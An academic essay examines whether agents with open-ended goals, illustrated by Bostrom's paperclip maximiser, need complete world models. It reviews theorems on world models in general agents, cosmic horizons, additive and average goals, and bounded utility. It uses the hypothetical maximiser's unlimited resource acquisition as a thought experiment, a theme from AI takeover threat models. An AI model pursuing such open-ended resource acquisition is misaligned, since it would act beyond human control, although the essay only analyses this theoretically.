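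The share of beliefs that never change a choice can stay well above zero if q, the chance that a belief changes a given choice, falls over time for some beliefs. Suppose q stays at 0.001 for half of an agent's beliefs, while for the other half it starts at 0.001 and falls by 1 per cent with each choice. After 5,000 choices, the agent should expect about 46 per cent of its beliefs never to have changed a choice. That share won't fall below about 45 per cent, however long the agent continues.

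These beliefs aren't fully idle, because under the strict definition a belief is relevant if any qₜ is above zero, whatever the sum. But if a belief could have mattered and never does, the results of the agent's actions won't correct it, just as they won't correct a fully idle one.

### Common first steps

An agent may have many plans for the distant future that all start the same way. If Bostrom is right about instrumental convergence, they will usually start with gathering resources. Facts that would help the agent decide between its later plans don't affect what it does now. The paperclip maximiser may need to know which alloy makes the best wire, but if it will spend the next thousand years acquiring matter whichever alloy is best, the answer won't affect any choice it makes in that time. An agent with an extremely open-ended goal could therefore be acting on a rather small part of its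 world model.

The objection relies on a coarse description of the first step. "Gather resources" covers mining iron, building solar panels, sending out probes and making trading partners, and the best mix may depend on what the agent will do later. An agent that will need iron has reason to start near iron. Bostrom similarly warns that one can predict that such an agent would pursue these intermediate goals, but not the specific actions it would take. Some facts about the later plan would therefore affect the first step, at least slightly. But if the later uses all need much the same resources, or if the agent can easily convert one resource into another, many such facts would make no difference.

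Facts that make no difference yet may still matter later, because the agent will eventually have to choose an alloy. Suppose the agent first decides whether to gather resources and then chooses between acts A and B from the earlier example, and that gathering is best whether or not F is true. At a credence of 20 per cent in F, learning whether F is true is worth nothing to the first decision and 1.2 to the second. If the agent can learn this only during the first stage, it has a reason to look now and keep a record, although the record won't affect what it gathers.

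Nilsson and Lauritzen's 2000 version of the influence-diagram test can represent this case, because it allows for agents that make several decisions. Van Merwijk and colleagues prove that no test based on the diagram's arrows alone could rule out more facts about the environment, provided that the agent can choose well at each stage without knowing what rules it followed at earlier ones. An agent that forgets nothing always meets this condition. The extended test checks each observation separately for each decision, so the same fact can be useless for the first decision and useful for the second. It deletes the arrow for an observation that can't help, then checks the others again, because one deletion can make another observation useless. For example, a record kept only for a later decision becomes useless if it can't improve that decision.

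The reply fails if the later decision never comes. Suppose the maximiser's resources grow by 2 per cent a year, it can turn them into paperclips at any time, and it doesn't care when the paperclips exist. Waiting another year then always yields 2 per cent more paperclips. An agent that reasons this way and has no deadline will never make a paperclip, and its beliefs about how to make them will never affect what it does. Physical limits may prevent this, since Bostrom expects the expansion of the universe eventually to make further acquisition impossible, and the agent would then gain nothing by waiting. The reply also fails if the later decision comes but the same option is best whatever the fact turns out to be, as with act C.

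A belief can be idle even when the fact it concerns will affect a choice, if the agent will get better evidence before it needs the fact. Suppose the maximiser is wrong about which alloy makes the best wire, but will certainly test every alloy thoroughly before it builds a factory. The fact about alloys will affect its choice, but its present belief won't, because the test results will replace it first. If the present belief also has no effect on which tests the agent runs or how it reads them, then the belief is fully idle, even though the fact is very important to the agent's goal.

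## Theorems on how much of the world a successful agent must model

Decision theory can show whether a particular fact could change a particular choice. Other results assume that an agent already succeeds and show what its behaviour must reflect about the world. If an agent couldn't reach its goal without accurate beliefs about everything its actions can change, all of those beliefs would bear on its actions.

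An early result of this kind is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. Under several strong assumptions, it shows that a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way, not at random. Conant and Ashby count this fixed rule as a model, even though the rule could be to do the same thing in every state. The theorem is usually summarized as the claim that anything able to control a system must in some sense be a model of it, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that it proves much less.

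John Wentworth's 2021 essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* repairs the theorem, but only for a controller that may later face a rich enough range of tasks. The theorem in *General agents need world models*, by Richens and colleagues, similarly depends on a variety of tasks.

### The setting

The world in these theorems has a finite number of states, and in each state the agent picks one of a finite number of actions. Each transition has a probability, P. For example, if a driver who takes the bridge from the depot has a 30 per cent chance of crossing without delay, P is 0.3 for that transition. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 100 pairs of state and action. Each pair has 20 probabilities that add up to 1, so 19 of them can vary freely, and a complete world model consists of 1,900 numbers.

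Richens and colleagues assume that these numbers never change, that the agent always sees which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. The agent is goal-conditioned, meaning it acts on whichever goal it currently has. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the depot, taking the bridge and then arriving without a delay. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal may be to either repair a machine or find an engineer.

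Two numbers describe how capable the agent is. The goal depth n is the largest number of steps in a goal it can handle, and the failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, then for every goal up to depth n the agent's chance of success is at least 90 per cent of the best achievable chance. For a goal that the best possible agent would achieve half the time, this agent's chance is at least 45 per cent.

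### How choices reveal a probability

An observer can work out a transition probability from the agent's choices alone. Suppose the driver must cross the bridge 25 times, returning to the depot after each crossing, and must press a blue or red button before she starts. She succeeds with blue if at most r crossings are free of delays, and with red if more than r are. She can't improve her odds after choosing, so she should press the button for the likelier outcome. The observer sets this goal with r = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and notes the value at which she switches from red to blue.

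The table shows the odds around the switch when the true probability of a clear crossing is 0.3.

| r | Chance of at most r clear crossings (blue) | Chance of more than r clear crossings (red) | What an agent with δ = 0.1 presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 81% | Red |
| 6 | 34% | 66% | Red |
| 7 | 51% | 49% | Either |
| 8 | 68% | 32% | Blue |
| 9 | 81% | 19% | Blue |

A perfect agent switches to blue at r = 7, which suggests a probability of 7/25, or 0.28. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 may press the wrong button only if that button's chance is at least 90 per cent of the right one's. This is true only at r = 7, so the agent switches at 7 or 8, and the observer estimates 0.28 or 0.32 without seeing any crossings.

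Each crossing adds two steps to the goal, and pressing the button adds one, so 25 crossings make a goal of depth 51. Richens and colleagues prove that for any agent with failure rate δ on goals up to depth n, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

At depth 51, the right-hand side is the standard deviation of the share of clear crossings in 25 tries, divided by √(1 − δ). This standard deviation measures how much the share varies by chance, and it shrinks as the number of tries grows. The next table gives the bound for a failure rate of 0.1.

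| True probability | Largest possible error at depth 51 | Error divided by the probability | Depth that guarantees an error of at most half the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.6 | 81 |
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 2.1 | 881 |
| 0.001 | 0.0067 | 6.7 | 8,881 |

An agent that can handle goals of depth 51 must therefore be roughly right about common transitions. It could still treat a one-in-a-thousand event as impossible, or as several times more likely than it is. Richens and colleagues conclude that imperfect agents, and agents with limited horizons, need only a sparse model that covers the more common transitions. But the bound on the model's error shrinks toward zero as the goal depth n grows, even if the agent usually fails. An agent that kept a fixed failure rate on goals of every depth would have to be accurate about all transitions, including rare ones.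 Among these theorems, this result gives the strongest support for a link between long-range goals and complete world models.

The theorem also limits which beliefs can be idle. If two worlds differ in one transition probability by more than the sum of their error bounds, no single policy can be competent in both. Suppose the bridge is clear half the time, but the driver follows a policy suited to a world where it is clear three quarters of the time. The two bounds add up to about 0.20, less than the gap of 0.25, so she will fall below the required standard on at least one goal of depth 51. Her beliefs about the bridge and other common transitions therefore aren't idle.

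However, even an agent that serves every goal perfectly can have beliefs that never affect its actions. Suppose each state records two features, X and Y, which change at the same moment, and X causes Y. Richens and colleagues point out that the transition probabilities are almost always equally compatible with Y causing X. The agent can plan perfectly using those probabilities alone, so its belief about which feature causes the other never affects what it does. Serving more goals in a fixed world wouldn't make this belief relevant, but an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt implies that the agent would need causal knowledge if it had to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in the world itself.

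The theorem also concerns what an agent's policy encodes, which the agent need not consult. Richens and colleagues stress that they don't show that the agent plans with a model. An enormous table listing an action for every history and goal would meet their conditions if its entries were good enough.

### Short-sighted agents

The bound is uninformative for goals of depth 1, so Richens and colleagues prove a separate theorem about short-sighted agents, which pursue only goals that the next state will settle. Even if such an agent is perfect, its policy puts no limits on the value of any transition probability, because the agent only has to know which action gives it the best chance. A driver who cares only about the next crossing will prefer the bridge to the tunnel whether their chances of being clear are 90 and 80 per cent or 20 and 10 per cent.

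A goal with several steps can require more than a ranking. If the driver can meet the goal with either one clear crossing or three delays in a row, she has to compare P with (1 − P)³, and which is larger depends on the value of P.

The theorem about short-sighted agents supports the claim that a narrow agent can be badly wrong about the world without doing worse at its goals. But the agent in the theorem is narrow only in how far ahead its goals reach. It may still have to bring about any possible next state, so the content of its goals is broad.

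### An experiment, and some weaker assumptions

Richens and colleagues also tested whether an observer can recover a world model from an agent that breaks the theorem's conditions. They generated a random world with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on records of random behaviour in it. Agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. But at every depth tested, every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about it.

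The recovered models were still accurate on average. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly as n to the power −1/2, where n is the greatest goal depth at which an agent's average failure rate was at most 4 per cent. Agents that could handle goals four times as deep therefore had about half the error. The theorem's requirement that an agent be competent at every goal thus seems stricter than necessary, at least in a small world. The random world had no hidden or unreachable states, so the experiment provides no evidence about them.

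*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, if δ is below one half. The method needs this limit because an agent that picks a button by tossing a coin always gets at least half the best possible chance of success, and nothing can be learned from its choices.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough, ones that offer a choice between r clear crossings in a row and s delayed crossings in a row. Suppose the driver would rather aim for three delays in a row than one clear crossing, but would rather aim for one clear crossing than four delays. If she is a perfect agent, P must lie between about 0.28 and 0.32. For agents that don't choose at random, the error in an estimate based on such goals falls roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original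 theorem.

His other extension covers worlds that the agent can see only in part, and it holds even for an agent that sees nothing at all. The goals concern the real states of the world, so a blind agent may achieve one without ever finding out. If it moves at random, it will eventually make its 25 crossings, but it still has to know the odds to press the right button first.

The result depends on how one states the goals. Cifuentes notes that if goals concern only what the agent observes, a perfect agent does not need to know the underlying world. An agent that wants real paperclips may therefore need to know much more than one that wants a high reading on its paperclip counter. He also warns that the result might fail if the agent had to reach its goals quickly, because moving at random would no longer be the best strategy. Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) is another extension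 to random policies and partly hidden worlds.

### Many goals on demand or one long goal

The agent in these theorems must perform well on many goals, whereas the paperclip maximiser has only one. For every transition, some of those many goals have a best first step that depends on the transition's probability. The theorems therefore make every transition relevant through the range of goals they assume, much as Blackwell's theorem does by covering every possible decision problem. They do not guarantee that a single goal, however open-ended, would make every transition matter.

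An agent with one endless goal can have mostly idle beliefs even in a world that meets all of the theorem's assumptions. Suppose the world again has 20 states and 5 actions. One state is a working paperclip press, which produces more paperclips per step than any other state, and in every state one of the five actions leads to the press for certain. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, however long it runs, will always take that action. It doesn't matter where the other four actions lead, because no state is better than the press, so 80 of the agent's 100 beliefs about actions are idle (leaving ties aside). An agent that had to serve many goals in the same world would need to know about all 100.

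The same 80 beliefs can be idle even when the goal is broad. Suppose the agent values each of the 20 states differently, so that every state bears on how well it does. Those beliefs are still idle as long as the press is the best state and the agent can always reach it in one step. Something can therefore matter to the goal without affecting the agent's choice, which was one of the gaps in the argument that the idle share shrinks.

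One could reply that an open-ended goal brings many smaller goals with it. A paperclip maximiser that trades with people may have to do whatever they will pay for, and so serve many goals on demand. It will also face choices much like the driver's. For example, to decide whether r spare parts are enough for a fleet of 25 probes, it has to judge how likely it is that more than r probes will break down.

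This reply shows how the theorem could apply to a single goal, but not that it applies to the whole model. The maximiser chooses its own tasks, so it can turn down a strange request and never has to stock parts for a machine it would not build. How many transitions its smaller goals cover depends on its world as well as on how open-ended its overall goal is. The theorem also assumes that the agent can reach every state, so it doesn't cover facts about places the agent can never affect.

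### How much a policy for one goal encodes

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) studies an agent whose single goal is to maximise its reward over time. Each state gives the agent a reward, which can take any form as long as it is not the same in every state. The agent sees its current state and always takes the same action in the same state.

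Suppose an observer starts out knowing nothing about the transition probabilities, so that every possible world is equally likely. Harwood and colleagues calculate how much the observer learns about the world from being told which policy is best. The answer is exactly

n log₂ m bits,

where n is now the number of states and m is the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions this is about 46 bits, while the world model has 1,900 free numbers.

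The proof shows that every policy is best in an equally large share of possible worlds. A policy picks one of m actions in each of n states, so there are mⁿ policies, or about 95 trillion in a world with 20 states and 5 actions. For any two policies A and B, swapping the effects of their chosen actions in each state where they differ turns every world where A is best into a world where B is best. The swap preserves volume, so the two sets of worlds are equally large. Worlds where policies tie for best have zero volume, so they don't affect the result. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possible worlds to one part in mⁿ, which is log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits of information.

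For example, a machine is either running or stopped, and in either state its owner can oil it or leave it alone. The owner gets a reward whenever it is running. For each state and action, there is some probability that the machine will be running at the next step, which makes four probabilities in all. The best policy is to take the action with the higher probability in each state. There are four possible policies, so identifying the best one gives an observer two bits. The observer learns which action is better in each state, but not the probabilities themselves.

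For the same reason, the result is compatible with the theorem about short-sighted agents. The policy of an agent that looks only one step ahead shows which action is best in each state, so it can carry the full n log₂ m bits without putting limits on any single probability.

### Longer horizons add no bits

The number of bits is the same for every horizon that Harwood and colleagues consider. The agent may maximise its total reward over a fixed number of steps, its total reward over an endless future in which later rewards count for less, or its average reward over an endless future. If it looks only one step ahead, the result also requires that it have some chance of starting in each state. The breadth of the goal makes no difference either. A goal that rewards one state out of 20 and a goal that gives each state a different value both lead to policies that carry 46 bits.

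Measuring the idle share in bits counts against both forms of the argument. Suppose an agent's model stores each of the 1,900 numbers to ten binary digits, which takes 19,000 bits. The agent could act perfectly on a policy of 46 bits, so more than 99.7 per cent of the model would be idle whether the goal was narrow or open-ended. In a larger world the idle share would be even larger, because the number of transition probabilities grows roughly with the square of the number of states, while the policy grows only in proportion to the number of states.

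Adding goals, unlike lengthening one, can increase the total information that an agent's policies carry about the world. The best policies for two different rewards can together carry up to 93 bits, and each further reward can add up to 46 more, though overlap in what the policies reveal can reduce this. An agent that serves many goals can therefore encode the whole model when an agent with one endless goal does not.

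Counting beliefs instead of bits gives the opposite answer, because a policy can depend on a number while encoding very little about it. In almost all of the worlds that Harwood and colleagues consider, every action has some chance of leading to every state, so no action is certain to lead to the best next state. If the agent became certain that an action it never takes would lead there, it would start taking that action, at least if later rewards count for less. Its belief about where the action leads therefore bears on what it does, although we can infer from the policy only that some other action is better. Similarly, the agent would stop taking its current action if it became certain that this action led to the worst next state.

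If we count one belief for each pair of state and action, the share of idle beliefs is therefore zero in almost every such world. But this is true of both narrow and open-ended goals, so it supports only the strong form of the argument, not the weak form. The router and the burning tanker showed the same effect. The paperclip press is an exception because it involves an action that is certain to work, and worlds with such actions have zero volume in the calculation.

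A longer horizon does change which facts the policy's bits depend on. An agent that looks one step ahead only has to compare the immediate effects of its actions in its current state. An agent that looks further ahead also has to know how good each next state is, which depends on what it could do from there and where that would lead. A change in one probability can therefore alter its choices in states far from the one the probability concerns. This gives some support to the argument that the idle share shrinks, because each belief can bear on more choices even though the policy as a whole carries no more information.

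An agent may also need far more information to find the best policy than the policy itself contains. Suppose one road is clear 50 per cent of the time and another 51 per cent. The choice between them can be recorded in one bit, but an agent that learns only by trying them would need about 13,500 trips on each to have a 95 per cent chance of picking the better one. Once it has chosen, it has no further use for the records of those 27,000 trips unless the roads change. An agent with an open-ended goal may therefore have good reason to gather a great deal of evidence and still end up with a policy that reflects very little of it.

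The calculation covers only optimal policies that use no memory or randomness, in worlds the agent observes fully. Harwood and colleagues leave near-optimal policies for future work.

### Agents that are competent only in places

An agent that kept a fixed failure rate at every depth would need an arbitrarily accurate world model, but Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that no imperfect agent of the kind they study can keep its failure rate fixed in this way. Their proof covers agents that have no memory and don't choose at random, so for a given goal they always take the same action in the same state.

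The proof works by repetition. Suppose the agent's chance of achieving some goal is at least 1 per cent below the best possible chance. If it must achieve that goal 230 times in a row, returning to the starting state each time, the shortfall compounds. Its chance of completing the whole series is less than a tenth of the best possible chance, since 0.99²³⁰ is about 0.099. With enough repetitions, its failure rate will exceed any given threshold below 1.

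The bound that Richens and colleagues prove tightens with greater depth only if the failure rate δ doesn't rise too fast, which weakens the link between long-range goals and complete models. Suppose 1 − δ shrinks by 1 per cent with each extra step of depth. For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the bound on the error is then smallest at a depth of about 100, where it is roughly 0.12, and grows at greater depths. The agent may know the probability more accurately than that, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

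Lu and colleagues therefore certify an agent's accuracy one transition at a time. In their version of the driver's choice, one button requires exactly r clear crossings and the other requires exactly r + 1. Their procedure checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with a failure rate of δ, which must be below one half, on goals about that transition. If the agent passes with k crossings, the error in the probability its choices reveal is at most

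1 / (2(k + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

With 25 crossings and a failure rate of 0.1, this bound is 0.055 for a transition with a probability of 0.5, about half the earlier bound of 0.105. For a probability of 0.001, it is 0.024, compared with 0.0067 earlier. The new method is therefore more informative about common transitions, but at this depth it is even less informative about rare ones. It also requires the tester to know the true probability or have a good estimate of it, so it is a way to audit an agent in a world the tester already understands.

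To test the procedure, Lu and colleagues trained ten agents on 4,000 steps of random movement in a world with 20 states and 5 actions. When an agent had no experience of an action's effect, its model treated every next state as equally likely. The error on certified transitions fell as the goals got deeper, while the error on other transitions stayed high.

They then built a 625-cell maze and had an agent plan its route using an imperfect model. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent fetched the key and reached the door by a nearly optimal path. But it wandered and often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification.

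The agent's mistakes about the pen and paper did it no harm while it was fetching the key. An agent that only ever had to open that door could have kept those mistakes indefinitely, but one that might also have to write something would need to correct them. The maze illustrates how a wider range of tasks can make more of an agent's errors harmful. It doesn't show that one open-ended goal would have the same effect, because an agent with a single goal can often choose a route through the parts of the world it already models well.

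Failure doesn't always reveal a false belief either. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model in which the same behaviour would count as competent. They make no claim about transitions that fail certification, because poor performance there could come from a bad model or from bad planning with a good one.

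## Counterexamples from facts about places and times the agent cannot affect

The theorems about successful agents assume that an agent can get from any state of its world to any other. In our universe, no agent can change the past, and the expansion of space seems to put most galaxies permanently out of reach. Beliefs about such places and times are the clearest candidates for beliefs that never affect an agent's actions, however broad and long-range its goal. Whether they do affect its actions depends mostly on how the goal combines the value of what happens at different places and times.

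### The cosmic event horizon

A signal sent from Earth today will never reach most of the galaxies in the observable universe. Galaxies that gravity doesn't hold together move apart as the space between them expands, and the expansion is speeding up. According to the standard cosmological model, the distances between them will eventually double about every 12 billion years.

Suppose they did so from now on. During the first doubling, light leaving today would cover about 8.7 billion light years, measured on a map of where the galaxies are now. Everything ahead of it would then be twice as far apart, so it would cover half as much of the map during the second doubling, a quarter as much during the third, and so on. These distances add up to about 17.3 billion light years, and the light would never get further than that on the map.

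Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates the limit more exactly as 16.5 billion light years. Cosmologists call this boundary the event horizon, and Ord calls everything inside it the affectable universe. The affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, while the observable universe, which extends to 46.4 billion light years, contains about 400 billion. The paperclip maximiser could therefore never add a paperclip to about 95 per cent of the galaxies in the observable universe.

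But a galaxy beyond the horizon can still matter, because someone there might set out for a galaxy that the agent could also reach. Ord shows that this is possible only if the galaxy they start from is now within 33 billion light years of the agent, twice the distance to the horizon.

| Distance now (billion light years) | Share of the observable universe by volume | Can the agent affect it? | Can current events there affect anything within the agent's reach? |
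|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 16.5 | 4.5% | Yes | Yes |
| 16.5 to 33 | 31.5% | No | Yes |
| 33 to 46.4 | 64% | No | No |

The maximiser may need to know whether it has a rival 25 billion light years away, since the two could compete for the galaxies in between. The best examples of useless facts are therefore about what is happening now more than 33 billion light years away.

Open-ended goals don't make these facts more useful, because about three galaxies a year pass out of the agent's reach. In about 150 billion years, an agent that had stayed here could affect only the Local Group, which consists of our galaxy and 54 others. A belief about a distant galaxy might affect where the agent sends its probes this century, then stop bearing on its actions once the galaxy is out of reach.

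All of this assumes that the expansion keeps accelerating. The standard model attributes the acceleration to dark energy, an unknown form of energy whose density stays the same as space expands. Physicists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is −1 in the standard model. Ord explains that there would still be a limit if w were anywhere between −1 and −1/3. If w were above −1/3, the limit would disappear, and light could eventually pass any number of galaxies.

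Recent measurements suggest that dark energy may change over time. *Thawing quintessence and transient cosmic acceleration in light of DESI* (2025) interprets data from DESI, a project that maps galaxies to measure the universe's expansion, as a sign that the acceleration of this expansion may be temporary. The evidence for change has since weakened. According to *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026), recalibrating one set of supernovae (exploding stars) reduced its significance from 4.2 to 3.2 standard deviations. If dark energy were constant, a discrepancy of at least 4.2 standard deviations would arise by chance about once in 37,000 tries, and one of at least 3.2 about once in 700.

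The review *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026) calls the evidence that dark energy is changing a "dataset-dependent indication rather than a settled discovery". The standard model isn't secure either, since Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of a major galaxy survey don't quite fit it. But a change in dark energy would remove the horizon only if dark energy weakened so much that the expansion stopped accelerating.

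This uncertainty matters because an agent acts on what it believes about the horizon. If the maximiser thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the acceleration will end, it may prepare for a journey to a galaxy 40 billion light years away, and its beliefs about how much iron is there may affect the preparations. Even if the journey is impossible, those beliefs are idle only once the agent is sure enough of the horizon to stop planning for the journey.

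### Lost past events and equivalent hypotheses

No agent can affect the past, but past facts often matter because they have left traces. Anyone digging in a street needs to know where someone laid a gas pipe in 1960. Now suppose that every trace of an event has gone, so that the world is exactly the same today as it would be if the event had never happened. Then for every act,

P(future | act, present, past event) = P(future | act, present).

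An agent that knows the present does not need to know about a past event to predict what its acts will lead to. What an Egyptian farmer ate one morning 4,000 years ago may be almost a fact that such an agent never needs. His breakfast probably affected where some atoms are now, and those atoms are within the agent's reach, but whether anyone could use such details is a separate question.

Information about the distant past is also lost because, as Ord points out, we mostly see each remote region as it was in one period. Light from earlier periods has already passed us, and nobody preserved what it carried. Very few particles travel at the intermediate speeds needed to bring the same information later.

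A belief about which of two hypotheses is true is also useless if both give every outcome the same probability under every act, because shifting credence from one to the other can't change which act has the highest expected payoff. One example, from the theorems on world models, is a belief about which of two simultaneous features causes the other.

The size of the universe may be another example. *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* argues that horizons limit what we can learn from observation about the geometry of the universe on the largest scales. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), a paper on choice under uncertainty, cites an estimate, with 99 per cent confidence, that the universe is at least 7.7 times as large as the part we can observe. We can't tell by observation whether the universe is infinite or finite but larger than that. A router or a paperclip maximiser would see the same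 results from its actions in either case.

Such a question can still have a true answer. *Concluding Perspective*, an essay on cosmology, asks why galaxies we could never observe should be any less real than galaxies that will come into view in a trillion years. An agent can be right or wrong about the galaxies it could never observe, but the results of its actions will never show which.

### Distant facts as evidence about physical laws

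One reply is that unreachable things are evidence about laws that also hold here. This is true of some of them. Astronomers measure distance partly by redshift, which is how much the expansion of the universe has stretched an object's light. According to Ord, every galaxy with a redshift above 1.8 is beyond the horizon. Turyshev (2026), in *Dark Energy After DESI DR2*, reports that DESI's measurements extend to a redshift of about 2.5 and include one at 2.33 based on the light that hydrogen gas absorbs. So astronomers are using matter we can never reach to learn how dark energy behaves, which determines how many galaxies we could reach.

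In this case the law affects the agent's plans, and the distant gas matters only as evidence for the law. If the maximiser changed its belief about the gas but kept its belief about dark energy, it would send the same probes to the same places. The graphical test for zero value gives the same result. The law is a common cause of how the gas looks and how the probes fare, so once the agent knows the law, the graph has no open path from the gas to the payoff.

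However, a belief can affect action even when its object matters to the agent only as evidence. Dark clouds matter to a walker only as evidence of rain, but if she stopped believing in them, she would normally stop expecting rain and leave her umbrella at home. Similarly, an agent that is still unsure about dark energy can use its records of distant gas, and may need them again if someone proposes a new theory. A belief about a distant object is idle only if changing it wouldn't lead the agent to revise any belief that bears on its actions.

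Many distant facts pass this stricter test, or come very close, because the agent usually learns very little about a law from one more object. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, a Dark Energy Survey analysis, uses 1,623 supernovae, plus about 200 from older samples. If their errors were independent, leaving one out would increase the uncertainty by about 0.03 per cent, because uncertainty would shrink with the square root of the number of supernovae. Facts with no bearing on the law, such as the number of moons around a planet in one of the supernovae's galaxies, would make even less difference.

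The reply fails completely for current events more than 33 billion light years away. We will also never see current events beyond the horizon. Light emitted today by a galaxy 20 billion light years away will never reach us, although a traveller who set out towards the galaxy could meet it. If the galaxy were more than 33 billion light years away, even a traveller could never meet its light. Astronomers can see some of these regions as they were long ago and use that old light as evidence about laws, but current events there can never be evidence for anyone who starts from here.

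### Additive goals

An agent may still care about what exists in places it can't affect. The paperclip maximiser might want as many paperclips as possible in the whole universe, including any that strangers make beyond the horizon. If its goal is additive, meaning that the total value is the sum of the values of separate regions or individuals, those distant paperclips make no difference to what it should do.

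Let R(a, s) be the value of everything the agent can affect if it takes act a in state s, and let K(s) be the value of everything else. The total is U(a, s) = R(a, s) + K(s), and K doesn't depend on the act. The difference in expected value between acts a and b is then

Σₛ P(s) [R(a, s) + K(s)] − Σₛ P(s) [R(b, s) + K(s)] = Σₛ P(s) [R(a, s) − R(b, s)].

K, the number of paperclips in the unreachable galaxies, cancels out when the agent compares two acts. If act a makes ten paperclips and act b makes seven, act a is better by three, whether K is zero or 10²⁰. The agent doesn't need to know K or even have an opinion about it. Bostrom describes the goal of maximising the number of paperclips in the agent's "future lightcone", the region of space and time that it could still affect. This goal leaves K out from the start.

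The subtraction needs care if K could be enormous. *Exceeding Expectations* derives a distribution for the volume of the universe in which the chance of a volume V is proportional to V^(−5/3). Each time the volume doubles, the chance that the universe is at least that large falls by only 37 per cent, so the average volume is infinite. If the amount of value grows with the volume, the expected total is infinite for every act, and an agent that compares expected totals can't rank them. An agent avoids this problem if it first calculates how much better one act is than another in each state and then averages those differences, because K cancels within each state.

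So an additive goal makes beliefs about K idle if the agent compares its acts in the right order. These beliefs could make up a large part of a world model. If the maximiser kept an equally detailed file on each of the 400 billion galaxies in the observable universe, most of the files would be about galaxies it could never affect. Its idle share would then level off well above zero, contrary to the strong form of the argument, though it could avoid this by not keeping the files.

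The weak form survives, because nearly all of these files would be idle for the warehouse router too.

### Averages and the Egyptology objection

Beliefs about unreachable things can matter a great deal to an agent that wants to raise an average. Suppose N people exist, with average welfare A, and the agent can add one more person with welfare w. The change in the average is

(NA + w) / (N + 1) − A = (w − A) / (N + 1).

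Adding a person at welfare 5 raises average welfare only if the existing average is below 5. Suppose the agent can affect a region of 10 billion people whose average welfare is 4, and another 90 billion people live beyond its reach.

| Average welfare of the unreachable people | Overall average | Effect of adding a person at welfare 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | Raises the average |
| 5 | 4.9 | Raises the average |
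| 6 | 5.8 | Lowers the average |

The agent's choice changes when the average welfare of the people it can't reach passes about 5.1. It can't help these people, but it has to know how well off they are to decide whether to create someone here. It wouldn't need to know this if every option left the same number of people in existence and it knew what each option would do. Raising one person's welfare by a point would then raise the average no matter how well off everyone else was.

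Philosophers treat this dependence as an objection to the average view in population ethics, the part of ethics concerned with how many people there should be and how well off they are. On the average view, whether it would be good to have a child today depends partly on how well off the ancient Egyptians were, because the average includes everyone who has ever lived. It seems absurd that prospective parents should have to study Egyptology to decide whether to have a child. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, traces the objection to Jeff McMahan in 1981 and Derek Parfit in 1984.

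Wilkinson notes that some versions of egalitarianism have similar implications, since how much inequality an act creates depends on how well off everyone else is. So do theories on which a person's welfare depends on whether their desires come true. On such a theory, whether it is good to light a candle in a Roman general's tomb may depend on what the general wanted, even if no record of his wishes survives.

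The objection is about which moral theory is true, and it doesn't rule out an agent whose goal is an average. An agent built to maximise average welfare would have a use for Egyptology, whether or not that is absurd. But it would need only two numbers about the people it can't affect: how many there are and how well off they are on average. Its beliefs about the colour of their houses wouldn't bear on its actions unless the colour was evidence of their welfare.

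Philosophers call a goal separable if its ranking of outcomes never depends on unaffected people, so that A is at least as good as B exactly when A with some extra people is at least as good as B with the same extra people. Wilkinson explains that a separable goal must be additive if only welfare matters, it makes no difference who has it, a one-person world is better the better off that person is, and the range of possible outcomes is wide enough. Among goals that meet these conditions, then, only an additive one guarantees that an agent can ignore the people it can't affect.

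### Goals with a ceiling

Even an agent that cares only about the total number of paperclips may need to know about distant places if the value it assigns to that total has an upper limit. Suppose the maximiser can either make 10 paperclips for certain or take an even chance of making 22 or none. The table shows which option has the higher expected value under four ways of valuing a total of x paperclips, for different numbers of paperclips out of reach.

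| Value of x paperclips | None elsewhere | 90 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| x | Gamble | Gamble |
| x, up to a maximum of 100 | Gamble | Safe option |
| x / (x + 100) | Safe option | Gamble |
| 1 − e^(−x/100) | Gamble | Gamble |

The goal in the first row is additive and has no ceiling, so the distant paperclips add the same value to every option and cancel out. In the second row, the 90 existing paperclips leave room for only ten more, which the safe option is certain to fill and the gamble has only an even chance of filling. In the third row, the value never quite reaches its ceiling of 1, so another paperclip is always an improvement, but the distant paperclips still change the choice.

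The last row shows that a ceiling doesn't always have this effect. The 90 distant paperclips multiply what each option adds by the same factor, e^(−0.9), so they can't change the ranking. An uncertain number of distant paperclips wouldn't change it either, as long as that number was independent of the agent's own luck.

Bounded value has become important in a debate about tiny probabilities of enormous gains. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years, then for a slightly lower chance of 100 years, and so on. Each swap looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 swaps the chance of getting any extra life is less than one in 10²¹.

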